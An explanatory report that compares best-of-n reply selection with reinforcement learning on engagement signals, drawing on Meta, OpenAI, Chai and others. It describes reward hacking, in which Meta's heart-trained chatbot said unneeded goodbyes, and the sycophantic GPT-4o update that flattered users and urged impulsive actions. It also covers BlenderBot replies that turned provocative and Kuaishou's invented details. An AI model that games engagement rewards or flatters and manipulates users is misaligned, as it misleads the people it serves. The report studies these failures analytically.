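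Chai's stated goals have stayed close to the measures in its papers. On its timeline, the company lists user revenue and screen time as goals for 2025. In a press release, Chai (2026) described safety as "a performance metric, not a filter" and said it builds suicide-prevention guidance into training.

Chai has also moved towards changing the model itself. Irvine and colleagues had presented best-of-n as a quick first step before reinforcement learning, and the company promised in its blog post to write a sequel on getting the same quality from a single reply. On its *AI Post Training* page, Chai reports continued improvement from applying ten times as much reinforcement learning compute to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and is more than 250 times the size of the GPT-J chatbot in the 2023 tests.

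## What is gained and lost by training the preference into the model?

Developers can use the same reward model to train the language model until its first attempt is about as good as the best of four from the original model. This avoids the extra computation of generating several responses each time. But training can also change a model in ways that selection can't, and in live tests it has both raised and lowered engagement.

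### From winners to new weights

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers. Lambert suggests training another copy of the model on randomly chosen answers as a check. If the copy trained on the highest-scoring answers does no better, the scores added nothing useful.

A model fine-tuned to imitate the old model's best-of-n outputs perfectly would match them with a single sample, but real fine-tuning can fall well short of that. Nextdoor's fine-tuned generator, for example, mostly copied the start of each post, so Zeng and colleagues kept using ChatGPT with a prompt.

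In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) developed a closer imitation of best-of-n, which they call distillation. A trained model can miss good texts that best-of-n would produce or write poor texts that it would avoid. Fine-tuning on winners mainly helps the model produce the good texts it would otherwise miss, but can leave it writing too wide a range of text. Scoring the model's own outputs during training mainly reduces the poor texts, but can leave the model repeating a narrow range. *BOND* combines both methods.

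The Google DeepMind team tested this on a summarisation model with n = 8. Fine-tuning on winners alone raised the summaries' reward percentiles the least. The combined method raised them about as much as training on the model's own outputs alone, and missed fewer of the texts that best-of-n would produce. The reward was unrelated to clicks, but the result suggests that the easiest training method captures only part of what selection achieves.

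Developers can also repeat the process, using each new model to write the next set of candidates. Sessa and colleagues point out that taking the best of n from a model that already matches best-of-n is equivalent to taking the best of n² from the original model. Two rounds with four candidates each therefore match best-of-16, and ten rounds with two candidates each match best-of-1,024.

Each round helps less than the one before, because winners vary less than the texts they came from. If scores are normally distributed, the first round of best-of-4 adds 1.03 standard deviations to the average score, the second adds 0.74 and the third adds 0.57. The risk of overoptimisation also builds up over successive rounds. Even with only two candidates per round, after ten rounds with the same scorer the model is in the range where selection began to backfire in some of the simulations by Kwa and colleagues.

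### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

Reinforcement learning skips the step of collecting winners and adjusts the weights directly towards higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the training maximises

average score − β · KL(new model ‖ original model)

A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original. If training reached the exact maximum, the probability of each text y would be proportional to

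original probability of y · exp(score of y / β)

With β = 0.5, for example, a text that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to it.

Best-of-n has almost the same form. It multiplies the probability of a text at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which equals n·exp((n − 1) · log u). Sessa and colleagues show that, apart from a correction for repeated texts, best-of-n solves the reinforcement learning problem exactly when the reward is log u and β is 1/(n − 1). Choosing n is therefore equivalent to choosing β. Best-of-4 corresponds to a β of 1/3, and best-of-16 to 1/15.

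Best-of-n is also nearly as efficient as the ideal form of reinforcement learning. If scores are normally distributed, the largest possible gain for a given KL divergence is √(2·KL) standard deviations. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64 and gains 1.03 standard deviations out of a possible 1.13. Best-of-16 gains 1.77 out of a possible 1.92. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, the outputs of best-of-n come close to those of the ideal solution for long texts when the number of candidates grows exponentially with text length.

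The two methods differ most in how they treat extreme scores. Suppose ordinary texts score between −3 and 3, and the reward model mistakenly gives a nonsensical text a score of 20. Best-of-4 makes that text at most four times as likely. Under the formula for reinforcement learning with β = 1, its odds relative to a text that scores zero rise by a factor of about 485 million.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it ignores the size of a scoring mistake. It also does more to avoid bad texts than to seek out exceptional ones: log u rises by 3.9 between the 1st percentile and the median, but only by 0.7 between the median and the top. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these properties make it more resistant to reward hacking. In practice, developers usually stop reinforcement learning long before it reaches its mathematical maximum, so the length of training, as well as β, limits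 the damage.

### Training ad text on clicks

Meta tested reinforcement learning on click data with 34,849 US advertisers over ten weeks in early 2024. Its Text Generation tool takes an advertiser's own text and suggests variations, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes AdLlama, the new model behind the tool. Meta fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on rewritten ads, then trained it against a click-based reward model.

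The training objective included the usual KL penalty, plus a length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. The reward score rose reliably, but after enough training steps the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The team used a small set of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to detect this and to choose which saved version of the model to release.

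Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than the control group's (p = 0.03), roughly a rise from 3.1% to 3.3%. Based on the standard error, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7% to 13%, so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain. These figures are adjusted for differences such as each advertiser's earlier click-through rate. The unadjusted gap was larger, with rates of 3.04% in the control group and 3.44% with AdLlama.

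The control group used a model trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate curated ad rewrites, without best-of-n sampling. The test therefore shows that training on clicks beat imitation, but not that it beat best-of-n sampling with the same reward model.

Selection might have done about as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the candidate texts' true click rates had a standard deviation equal to 10% of their average. Choosing the best of 16 would then raise clicks by about 4% if the scorer's true accuracy were the measured 57%, and by about 6.5% if it were 62%.

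Ad texts in both groups already went through some selection. Advertisers chose up to five variations per ad, and Meta's delivery system favoured the ones that performed best. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, although they created about the same number of ads. Some of the gain in clicks may therefore have come from giving the delivery system more texts to choose from. But the click rate also included new ads without AI-written text, so the effect on AI-written ads alone may have been larger than 6.7%.

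Researchers at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a language model on clicks without a separate reward model. DPO makes the winner of each pair of outputs more likely relative to the loser. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* reports that their first attempt failed. They trained the model to prefer 50,000 machine-written product titles that had drawn a higher click rate than the human title for the same item. In a live test, the model's titles beat the human ones only 42.1% of the time.

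Noise was a large part of the problem, because many titles had few views. A model trained on items with at most 100 views ordered 52.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 57.6% for a model trained on items with more than 500 views.

In the final system, the team gave more weight to titles with larger gains and less weight to results that did not repeat in a parallel copy of the test. They also had the system imitate the styles of successful titles when it wrote candidates. The system raised click-through rate by 1.11% over human titles. Because the candidates and the training both changed, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better training.

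### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta trained its AI characters in repeated cycles to make them more engaging. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight to users.

For each version, the team gathered recent conversations, had annotators judge replies, and updated the reward models. For each prompt, they then took candidate replies from the model in a pool that best suited it. They used the highest-scoring reply to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning, leaving out prompts whose best reply scored below a fixed threshold.

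The pool included models with 405 billion parameters, which Meta chose not to run for users because of the cost. The smaller model could therefore learn from replies it would rarely have produced on its own. After fine-tuning it on the winning replies and other data, the team used DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style, then reinforcement learning to raise engagement.

Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The best gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who used the characters.

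These gains are the highest of eight noisy results, so they are probably overestimates. They also reflect changes other than preference training. Adding image generation on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. In version 10, the model began creating images without being asked, which contributed to a further 2.1% gain. The main reward came from annotators' judgements, so the results are stronger evidence for training on engagement in general than for training on users' clicks and reactions.

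Training also needed fresh data. In one A/B test, the team trained the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or older versions. The recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Reward models also became less accurate on newer data. One trained on data up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of pairs from its latest batch but only 57.2% of pairs from the October batch. A best-of-n system would also have to replace an outdated reward model, but it wouldn't have to retrain the chatbot.

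Training fixed some problems that selection would have handled poorly. At one point, 75% of the model's replies in tests with Hindi speakers were in the wrong language. If each reply failed independently, all four candidates would be in the wrong language 32% of the time, leaving no correct one to select. The reward model also wrongly gave higher scores to English replies to Hindi prompts, so selection could have made the problem worse. New training data and extra preference pairs cut the failure rate to 1.5%.

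The model lost some ability at other tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of difficult mathematics, and 66.6% on the programming test MBPP, while Llama's own 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 68.0% and 86.0%. The gap was smaller on easier school mathematics, where version 7 scored 92.3% and the Llama chat model 95.1%. Version 7 came before the public launch, so training on the public's conversations can't explain these losses. Meta had included some of Llama's general training data to limit them. The model may have had less practice at mathematics and programming than the standard version. Best-of-n sampling can't erase abilities in this way, because it leaves the original model unchanged.

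### How version 12 failed

Version 12 looked like one of the best versions before users tried it. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while the figure for successful versions was usually between 50% and 65%. In the A/B test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The fall in depth is unlikely to be due to a rush of casual users, which could lower the average, because breadth barely changed.

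A warning had come from a different reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, which ranked version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of replies that the user-traffic reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a sign of trouble, aim for a win rate of about 60%, and try to keep it below 65%. Versions 13 to 15 followed these rules and raised engagement again, but the limit is only a rough guide because it is based mainly on one failure.

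The limit is low compared with the win rates from best-of-n. By the scorer's own ratings, choosing between two candidates produces a 67% win rate, and choosing among four produces 80%. Yet Chai used best-of-4 and kept more users. The products and scorers differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the win rate alone doesn't determine the risk. Best-of-4 reaches 80% by choosing among replies the model already writes fairly often, whereas training can reach 70% with replies the old model almost never wrote, and the reward model may have been trained on few examples of these.

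One visible symptom was a sharp rise in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, which the team tried to reduce by changing its annotation guidelines and data. But version 11 had increased depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone don't explain the later failure.

A separate experiment showed that correcting the reward model may not be enough. The team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emojis directly. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The chatbot had copied the style of earlier messages in the conversations, and training amplified this copying, so the team also began cleaning the training prompts.

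### Why Meta ranked with user signals but didn't train on them directly

After version 12, Meta used its predictions of user behaviour only as extra scores for ranking replies in the fine-tuning data, not in direct reinforcement learning.

One reason was that those signals were biased. For example, users tend to reward flattery at the end of a chat. Reinforcement learning can keep increasing such a bias as long as the score rises. Ranking limits the bias because the scorer can only choose from the replies it is given, and the chosen replies are one part of a larger training set. According to Nie and colleagues, this approach kept reward-model win rates below 70%.

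The user-signal scores would also have been a poor warning sign. In a small study, they trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, although real engagement had stalled or fallen by the end. They agreed closely with the preference reward model's scores, so they may have had some of the same errors.

Version 12 is at most indirect evidence that user signals are unsafe for reinforcement learning, because its misleading win rate appears to have come from a preference model trained on annotators' judgements of users' conversations, not from a model that predicted clicks or reactions. Han and colleagues found more direct evidence when they trained their chatbot to earn hearts and it learned to say unnecessary goodbyes.

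Ranking can also become unsafe over time. Meta rebuilds its set of winners for every version, so a bias in the scorer could grow over many cycles, as in repeated rounds of best-of-n. Meta could catch this through fresh annotations and A/B tests.

### Comparing selection with training

| | Best-of-n when serving users | Training on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Not needed | Needed, directly or through a provider |
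| Cost per reply | n replies plus scoring | One reply |
| Delay | Time for the slowest candidate, plus scoring | None added |
| Reversal | Switch off the scorer | Return to the old weights |
| Strength | Makes a text at most n times as likely | No fixed limit |
| New kinds of output | Only what the model already writes | Possible |

Training becomes cheaper than selection once a system generates enough replies. Suppose training costs $30,000 and each reply costs $0.0001 to generate. Best-of-4 adds $0.0003 per reply, so training pays for itself after 100 million replies. A service with Chai's volume, more than 70 million replies a day, would get there in under two days, while a small site might never do so. This calculation leaves out the cost of collecting data and repeating the training.

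Returning to old weights also removes everything else the new version learned. Meta's versions combined engagement training with fixes for refusals, repetition and language errors. A separate scorer can be changed without losing those fixes.

Training has a larger advantage when good outputs are rare. If only 1% of a model's subject lines mention that the water will be off until tonight, best-of-4 can raise that share to at most 4%. Under the ideal formula, reinforcement learning raises the share to 60% if these lines score 5β points higher than all the others.

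Under the same formula, reinforcement learning can't teach a model to produce a text whose original probability is zero, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero. In practice, learning from one prompt can change how a model answers others, so the limit isn't strict. But the more dependable way to teach a model something it never writes is to fine-tune it on examples from people or from a stronger model, as Meta did with its 405-billion-parameter models.

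An operator can also influence what the model writes without changing its weights. Lee and colleagues did this by showing the model how a click-trained scorer had ranked its drafts, then checked the revisions with an independent scorer trained on different experiments. One round of revision raised the average score by 0.355 points, equivalent to beating the first drafts about 59% of the time. The gain had fallen to 0.160 after three rounds, so prompting can also lead to overoptimisation within a few rounds.

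### Is there a live head-to-head test?

As of December 2026, no published A/B test appears to compare best-of-n with a model trained on the same engagement reward model. AdLlama's control was a supervised model, and Meta compared each version of its AI characters with an earlier version. Chai compared best-of-n with no selection.

Bie and colleagues at the video app Kuaishou tried DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms on push notifications before deciding to keep a fine-tuned generator with a separate selector. They found that clicks depend heavily on eye-catching details such as celebrities' names and specific numbers. Training against the reward model can teach the generator to add such details even when they don't match the video. The team considered that unacceptable, but gave no click rates or error rates for the versions trained this way. Their decision is evidence of a practical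 risk, but it doesn't show which method would have drawn more clicks.

Baidu's headline test can't separate the two methods either, because Chen and colleagues added reinforcement learning and a better selector at the same time.

In the older WebGPT experiments, which did not involve live engagement, human judges preferred answers from a version trained with reinforcement learning 58% of the time and best-of-64 answers 68% of the time. That result favours best-of-n on answer quality, but best-of-64 used far more computation per answer, and training methods have improved a great deal since 2021.

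*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that training will work. It describes a production test of a model trained by reinforcement learning to generate recommendations. Training improved some offline reward scores, but the main measures of live engagement changed only slightly, and the changes were not statistically significant. The researchers then limited the training updates to cases where the reward model seemed reliable. They ran the revised system in an A/B test at a different time, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

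A fair test would give each user one of four systems: the original model, the original with best-of-n, a model trained on the same reward scores, or the trained model with best-of-n. The fourth is important because companies often combine training with best-of-n. The test would also need to report how much computing each system uses and check for errors such as Kuaishou's invented details.

### Training a model to be selected from

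If an operator plans to keep using best-of-n, a generator with varied outputs may be more useful than the one with the best average output. A varied set with one excellent response could produce a better winner than four similar good ones.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes training a generator specifically for best-of-n sampling. Training rewards the quality of the selected output instead of the quality of each output on its own. The generator learns to mix its strongest responses with more varied ones, and it explores more as n grows. It still has to write n replies instead of one, but the results can be better than best-of-n sampling from the original model.

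Kuaishou uses a simpler version of the same idea by fine-tuning its generator to write notifications in different styles. The fine-tuning produced more winners and made them more varied. For example, the share of winners in the "practical" style rose from about 4% to about 11%. The selector had not changed, but it had better and more varied notifications to choose from.

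## What happens when a model is pushed too hard towards a reaction?

In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each described training a chatbot partly on users' reactions and getting behaviour that neither company wanted. Meta's chatbot, trained to get heart reactions, began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Users in live tests had responded well to both chatbots, so the usual measures of success did not reveal the problems.

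### Three versions of Meta AI

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model generated four replies, and training adjusted its weights towards the one a reward model scored highest, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training ran for roughly 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, so later replies came from a model already changed by earlier selections.

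The test used three reward models. The helpfulness model had a weight of 0.7 and the safety model 0.3 in every version, while the heart model had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The heart model therefore had about 9% of the total weight in the second version and 23% in the third. Meta assigned users at random to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
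|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | Control | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means going from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for that increase and 0.7% to 19% for the 9.7% increase. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent. But Meta randomised users, not prompts, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true intervals are wider. After correcting for this, the 28% increase would almost certainly still be statistically significant, but the 9.7% increase might not be.

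Han and colleagues report the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. Adding one point to every score would turn the 16% drop into a 10% drop. The differences in points are more informative. For a gap of 0.25 points, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that annotators would prefer the control version's reply about 56% of the time, and for a gap of 0.07 points, 52%. The loss was therefore moderate, but it was an average over all kinds of requests, while the extra hearts came from 280 replies in a million. Those hearts may represent many more satisfied users who never press the button, but the test can't measure how many.

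### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the heart model learned to give farewells high scores. A candidate that included a goodbye was therefore more likely to be chosen from its set of four, and training on the chosen responses made goodbyes more common in later sets.

In one of Meta's examples, a user only greeted the chatbot. The high-scoring reply was that it had been nice chatting, followed by a wish for a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the highest heart weight produced a goodbye every time. Han and colleagues saw this most often when a prompt was unclear or contained no real instruction.

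Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with a follow-up question, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often as the control. This probably has the same cause, since a question invites the user to continue and users tend to give hearts when a conversation is ending.

A helpfulness score could have penalized a premature goodbye. But Han and colleagues describe the three training goals as separate tasks, each with its own reward model and prompts. If so, the helpfulness model never scored replies to the prompts used to train the chatbot to earn hearts. Han and colleagues suggest that future versions reward a high heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high.

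The chatbot exploited a feature the team hadn't checked. They had guarded against longer replies, a better-known exploit, by checking that the heart score was only weakly correlated with length (0.10), and the average reply length changed by no more than 2%.

The goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts, although they are the most visible part of the failure. If a reply with a goodbye gets twice as many hearts as an average reply, as in the training data, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% rise must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. A filter that blocked the word "bye" would have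 left nearly all of these changes in place.

Lowering the heart weight to 0.1 removed the strangest conversations, but the model still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the control and asked half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues list this version as showing no visible reward hacking because it didn't repeat its goodbyes. Compared with the version weighted at 0.3, it had about a third of the gain in hearts and three fifths of the rise in goodbyes.

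The heart model's forecasts remained fairly accurate. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two heart-trained versions, while the actual gains were 9.7% and 28%, and both forecasts fall within the confidence intervals. A better predictor of hearts would therefore not have fixed the problem. Meta chose hearts because people who gave them were more likely to stay, and a chatbot that ends conversations early could weaken that link. Han and colleagues note that the exploit may affect long-term engagement but give no retention figures for the three versions.

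### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

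By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations that week. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, published on 2 May, explained that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory and used fresher training data.

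Offline evaluations of the new version's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the staff who try out each new model by hand thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than these impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

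Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that, to choose an update to GPT-4o, engineers made many versions of the model and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back each day.

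This procedure resembles best-of-n sampling, with whole models as the candidates and live users as the scorer. It didn't use a reward model, so it avoided the scoring errors that can make selection backfire. The company still chose a version that it withdrew three days after the full release.

### What did OpenAI establish about the cause?

OpenAI's accounts are good evidence about its own actions, but much weaker evidence about why the model became sycophantic. They establish that the update included a thumbs-based reward, that the release process had no test for sycophancy, that the tests it did include gave favourable results, and that some staff had doubts.

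In its second account, OpenAI hedged almost every causal claim. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believed that these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy back. It thought user feedback had likely amplified the shift, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

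One way to test the explanation is to train the same update without the thumbs reward and see whether the sycophancy disappears, but neither account reports such an experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write more definitely that OpenAI's teams traced the sycophancy to the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked. They don't describe the evidence for that finding, though, so they may be stating the same inference more firmly.

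There is also reason to doubt that the new reward was the whole cause. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If OpenAI first used the thumbs reward in the April update, as its second account implies, that reward can't have caused the flattery in GG. But in its first account, OpenAI said it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, so an earlier version may have learned from them in a different way.

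The two sources also differ on what the staff noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy before the release. Both could be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal review. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed a problem that the measurements did not show.

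Fortune quoted a guess by Kelsey Piper, then a senior writer at Vox, about why the A/B test had misled OpenAI. A flattering answer probably wins when a user compares two side by side, but constant flattery becomes irritating. This would explain why testers liked HH and others soon complained. It fits less well with the report that testers also returned more often, since irritated users would presumably come back less. The test may also have reflected the average user's preference accurately. The loudest critics on social media may have been a minority, while many others enjoyed the flattery. In that case, a longer A/B test might have produced the same result.

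OpenAI's tone team thought that HH did too much to keep the conversation going, while the Meta AI trained on heart reactions was too quick to end it. Both companies had rewarded a sign of approval, and the difference would have been hard to predict from the names of the buttons. Meta's chatbot developed its habit because of where in a conversation people pressed the heart. OpenAI has not published an equivalent analysis for thumbs.

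### What OpenAI disclosed later

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, directly against sycophancy by scoring replies for it and using the score as a reward signal (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced both the training reward and the test results. If it did, part of the improvement may come from sycophantic replies that the grader fails to detect.

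OpenAI kept learning from users' behaviour. It trained GPT-5's router, which decided which model should answer each message, partly on which responses people preferred and when they switched models by hand. The system card also lists measured correctness as a signal.

OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It said it also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH did well on daily returns, so that measure would have favoured the April update. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

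More evidence may come from legal action. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including user engagement, retention and sycophancy. Internal comparisons of models with and without the thumbs reward, if they exist, could settle the question of cause. In October 2026, eight states sued the company. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and then abused that trust. OpenAI answered that it has built protections for younger users and will continue to add more. The states' claims are allegations, and they don't change what outsiders know about how the April update went wrong.

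### Would best-of-n sampling fail in the same way?

Han and colleagues used best-of-four to train the chatbot, not to choose replies for users, so the effect of their heart model on live selection has to be calculated. But a scorer that overrates goodbyes will pick them too often, whether the chosen reply goes to a user or into the next round of training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any trait that a reply either has or lacks. Let g be 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. For a given prompt, both methods change the trait's frequency by

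Cov(g, w) / average of w

where Cov is the covariance over the base model's replies and w is the weight each method gives a reply: Uⁿ⁻¹ for best-of-n, where U is the reply's percentile, and exp(score / β) for ideal reinforcement learning. In both cases the trait becomes more common if replies that have it tend to carry more weight. Selection pressure can strengthen a bias in the scores but doesn't create one.

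The harm from best-of-n sampling depends on how highly the scorer ranks flattering replies. Suppose a tenth of a model's replies to some message are flattering. If those are always the highest-scoring tenth, best-of-four returns a flattering reply 34% of the time and best-of-16 returns one 81% of the time. If they always score between the 65th and 75th percentiles, best-of-four returns one 14% of the time, but best-of-16 does so only 0.9% of the time, because at least one of the 16 candidates nearly always scores higher. A scorer that mildly overrates flattery may therefore do little harm, while one that ranks it first will do more harm with every added candidate.

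Best-of-n also has a limit that training lacks. If 0.72% of replies contain "bye", the chance that at least one of four candidates does is 2.85%, so best-of-four can't exceed that rate even if the scorer always picks a goodbye when there is one. The 2.8% that Meta measured after training happens to be almost the same. But training can repeat the selection over several rounds, and if a goodbye always won, the rate could reach 10.9% in the second round and 37% in the third. Meta's KL penalty and other reward models kept the real rate far lower.

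The ceiling is reassuring only for rare traits, and sycophancy isn't always rare. Anthropic found it in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. Those figures count conversations, not single replies. But if a quarter of the possible replies to a message were sycophantic and the scorer always ranked them above the others, best-of-four would return a sycophantic reply 68% of the time.

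Good habits have no comparable protection against disappearing. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies end with a useful follow-up question and the scorer always gives those replies lower scores. The user then sees a question only if all four candidates contain one, which happens about 6% of the time. Meta's training cut follow-up questions by about half, so selection with the same scorer could in principle remove more of them than training did. Warnings, corrections and disagreement are also at risk if users react badly to them.

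Errors can also build up within a conversation. The ceiling applies to each reply separately, given what came before. Once a scorer picks a goodbye, it becomes part of the text the model continues, which may make further goodbyes more likely. Nie and colleagues saw a similar effect with emojis, which their chatbot copied from earlier messages. A user who types gibberish to a best-of-four chatbot could therefore still get a string of farewells, although the string would be slow to start if the base model rarely says goodbye.

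Selection is easier to undo than training, but that helps only if someone notices the problem. A scorer trained on hearts or thumbs would probably also do well in an A/B test that counts them, so the test could miss it. Because best-of-n generates the losing candidates along with the winner, an operator can compare how often "bye" appears among all the candidates and among the winners. The operator can then see what the scorer favours without training a second model. This works only for traits that someone has thought to count. Han and colleagues checked reply length, but they still had to read the conversations to find the goodbyes.

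## Does selecting for an audience make text less truthful or more manipulative?

Even with a perfect click predictor, best-of-n sampling will select a false subject line if that line would draw more clicks than the true ones. Whether false lines draw more clicks depends on the audience, and whether they are selected also depends on which audience actions the system rewards.

In experiments, selecting for some audience signals has favoured provocation or invented facts, while selecting for others has made replies friendlier. Most of the evidence on invented facts comes from simulated audiences, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is with real audiences.

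### One chatbot, several signals

Pang, Roller and colleagues ran the closest direct test of best-of-n in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). They used 3.1 million messages that Meta's social chatbot BlenderBot sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. They labelled each message by whether the user replied, how long the reply was, and whether it sounded positive or joyful, and trained a separate scorer on each label. In the test, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidates for each message and a scorer picked one.

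Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies, and GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted traits. As a control, the team also picked the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability.

| What the system selected for | Wins minus losses against ordinary replies (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
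| Nothing (ordinary replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Most probable text | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 43.0% |
| Any answer from the user | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% | 47.5% |
| An answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% | 46.0% |
| A positive answer of five words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 41.0% |
| A joyful answer of five words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% | 49.0% |

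Selecting replies that users were likely to answer at all produced the most controversial replies, and crowd workers liked them no better than ordinary ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking users into responding again. Selecting for joy in the user's answer halved the share of controversial replies.

Each percentage comes from 200 replies. Without selection, 34 were controversial, compared with 49 when selecting for any answer and 17 when selecting for joy. The fall to 17 is probably real, but the evidence for the rise to 49 is weaker, and the differences in unfriendliness could easily be due to chance. Most of the increase in questions appeared even when the system picked the most probable text, so that increase may have little to do with engagement.

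Chai's "user continues" scorer was trained on nearly the same label as the "any answer" scorer here. Provocation may therefore help explain why Chai's scorer did the least for retention, although BlenderBot was a different chatbot with different users.

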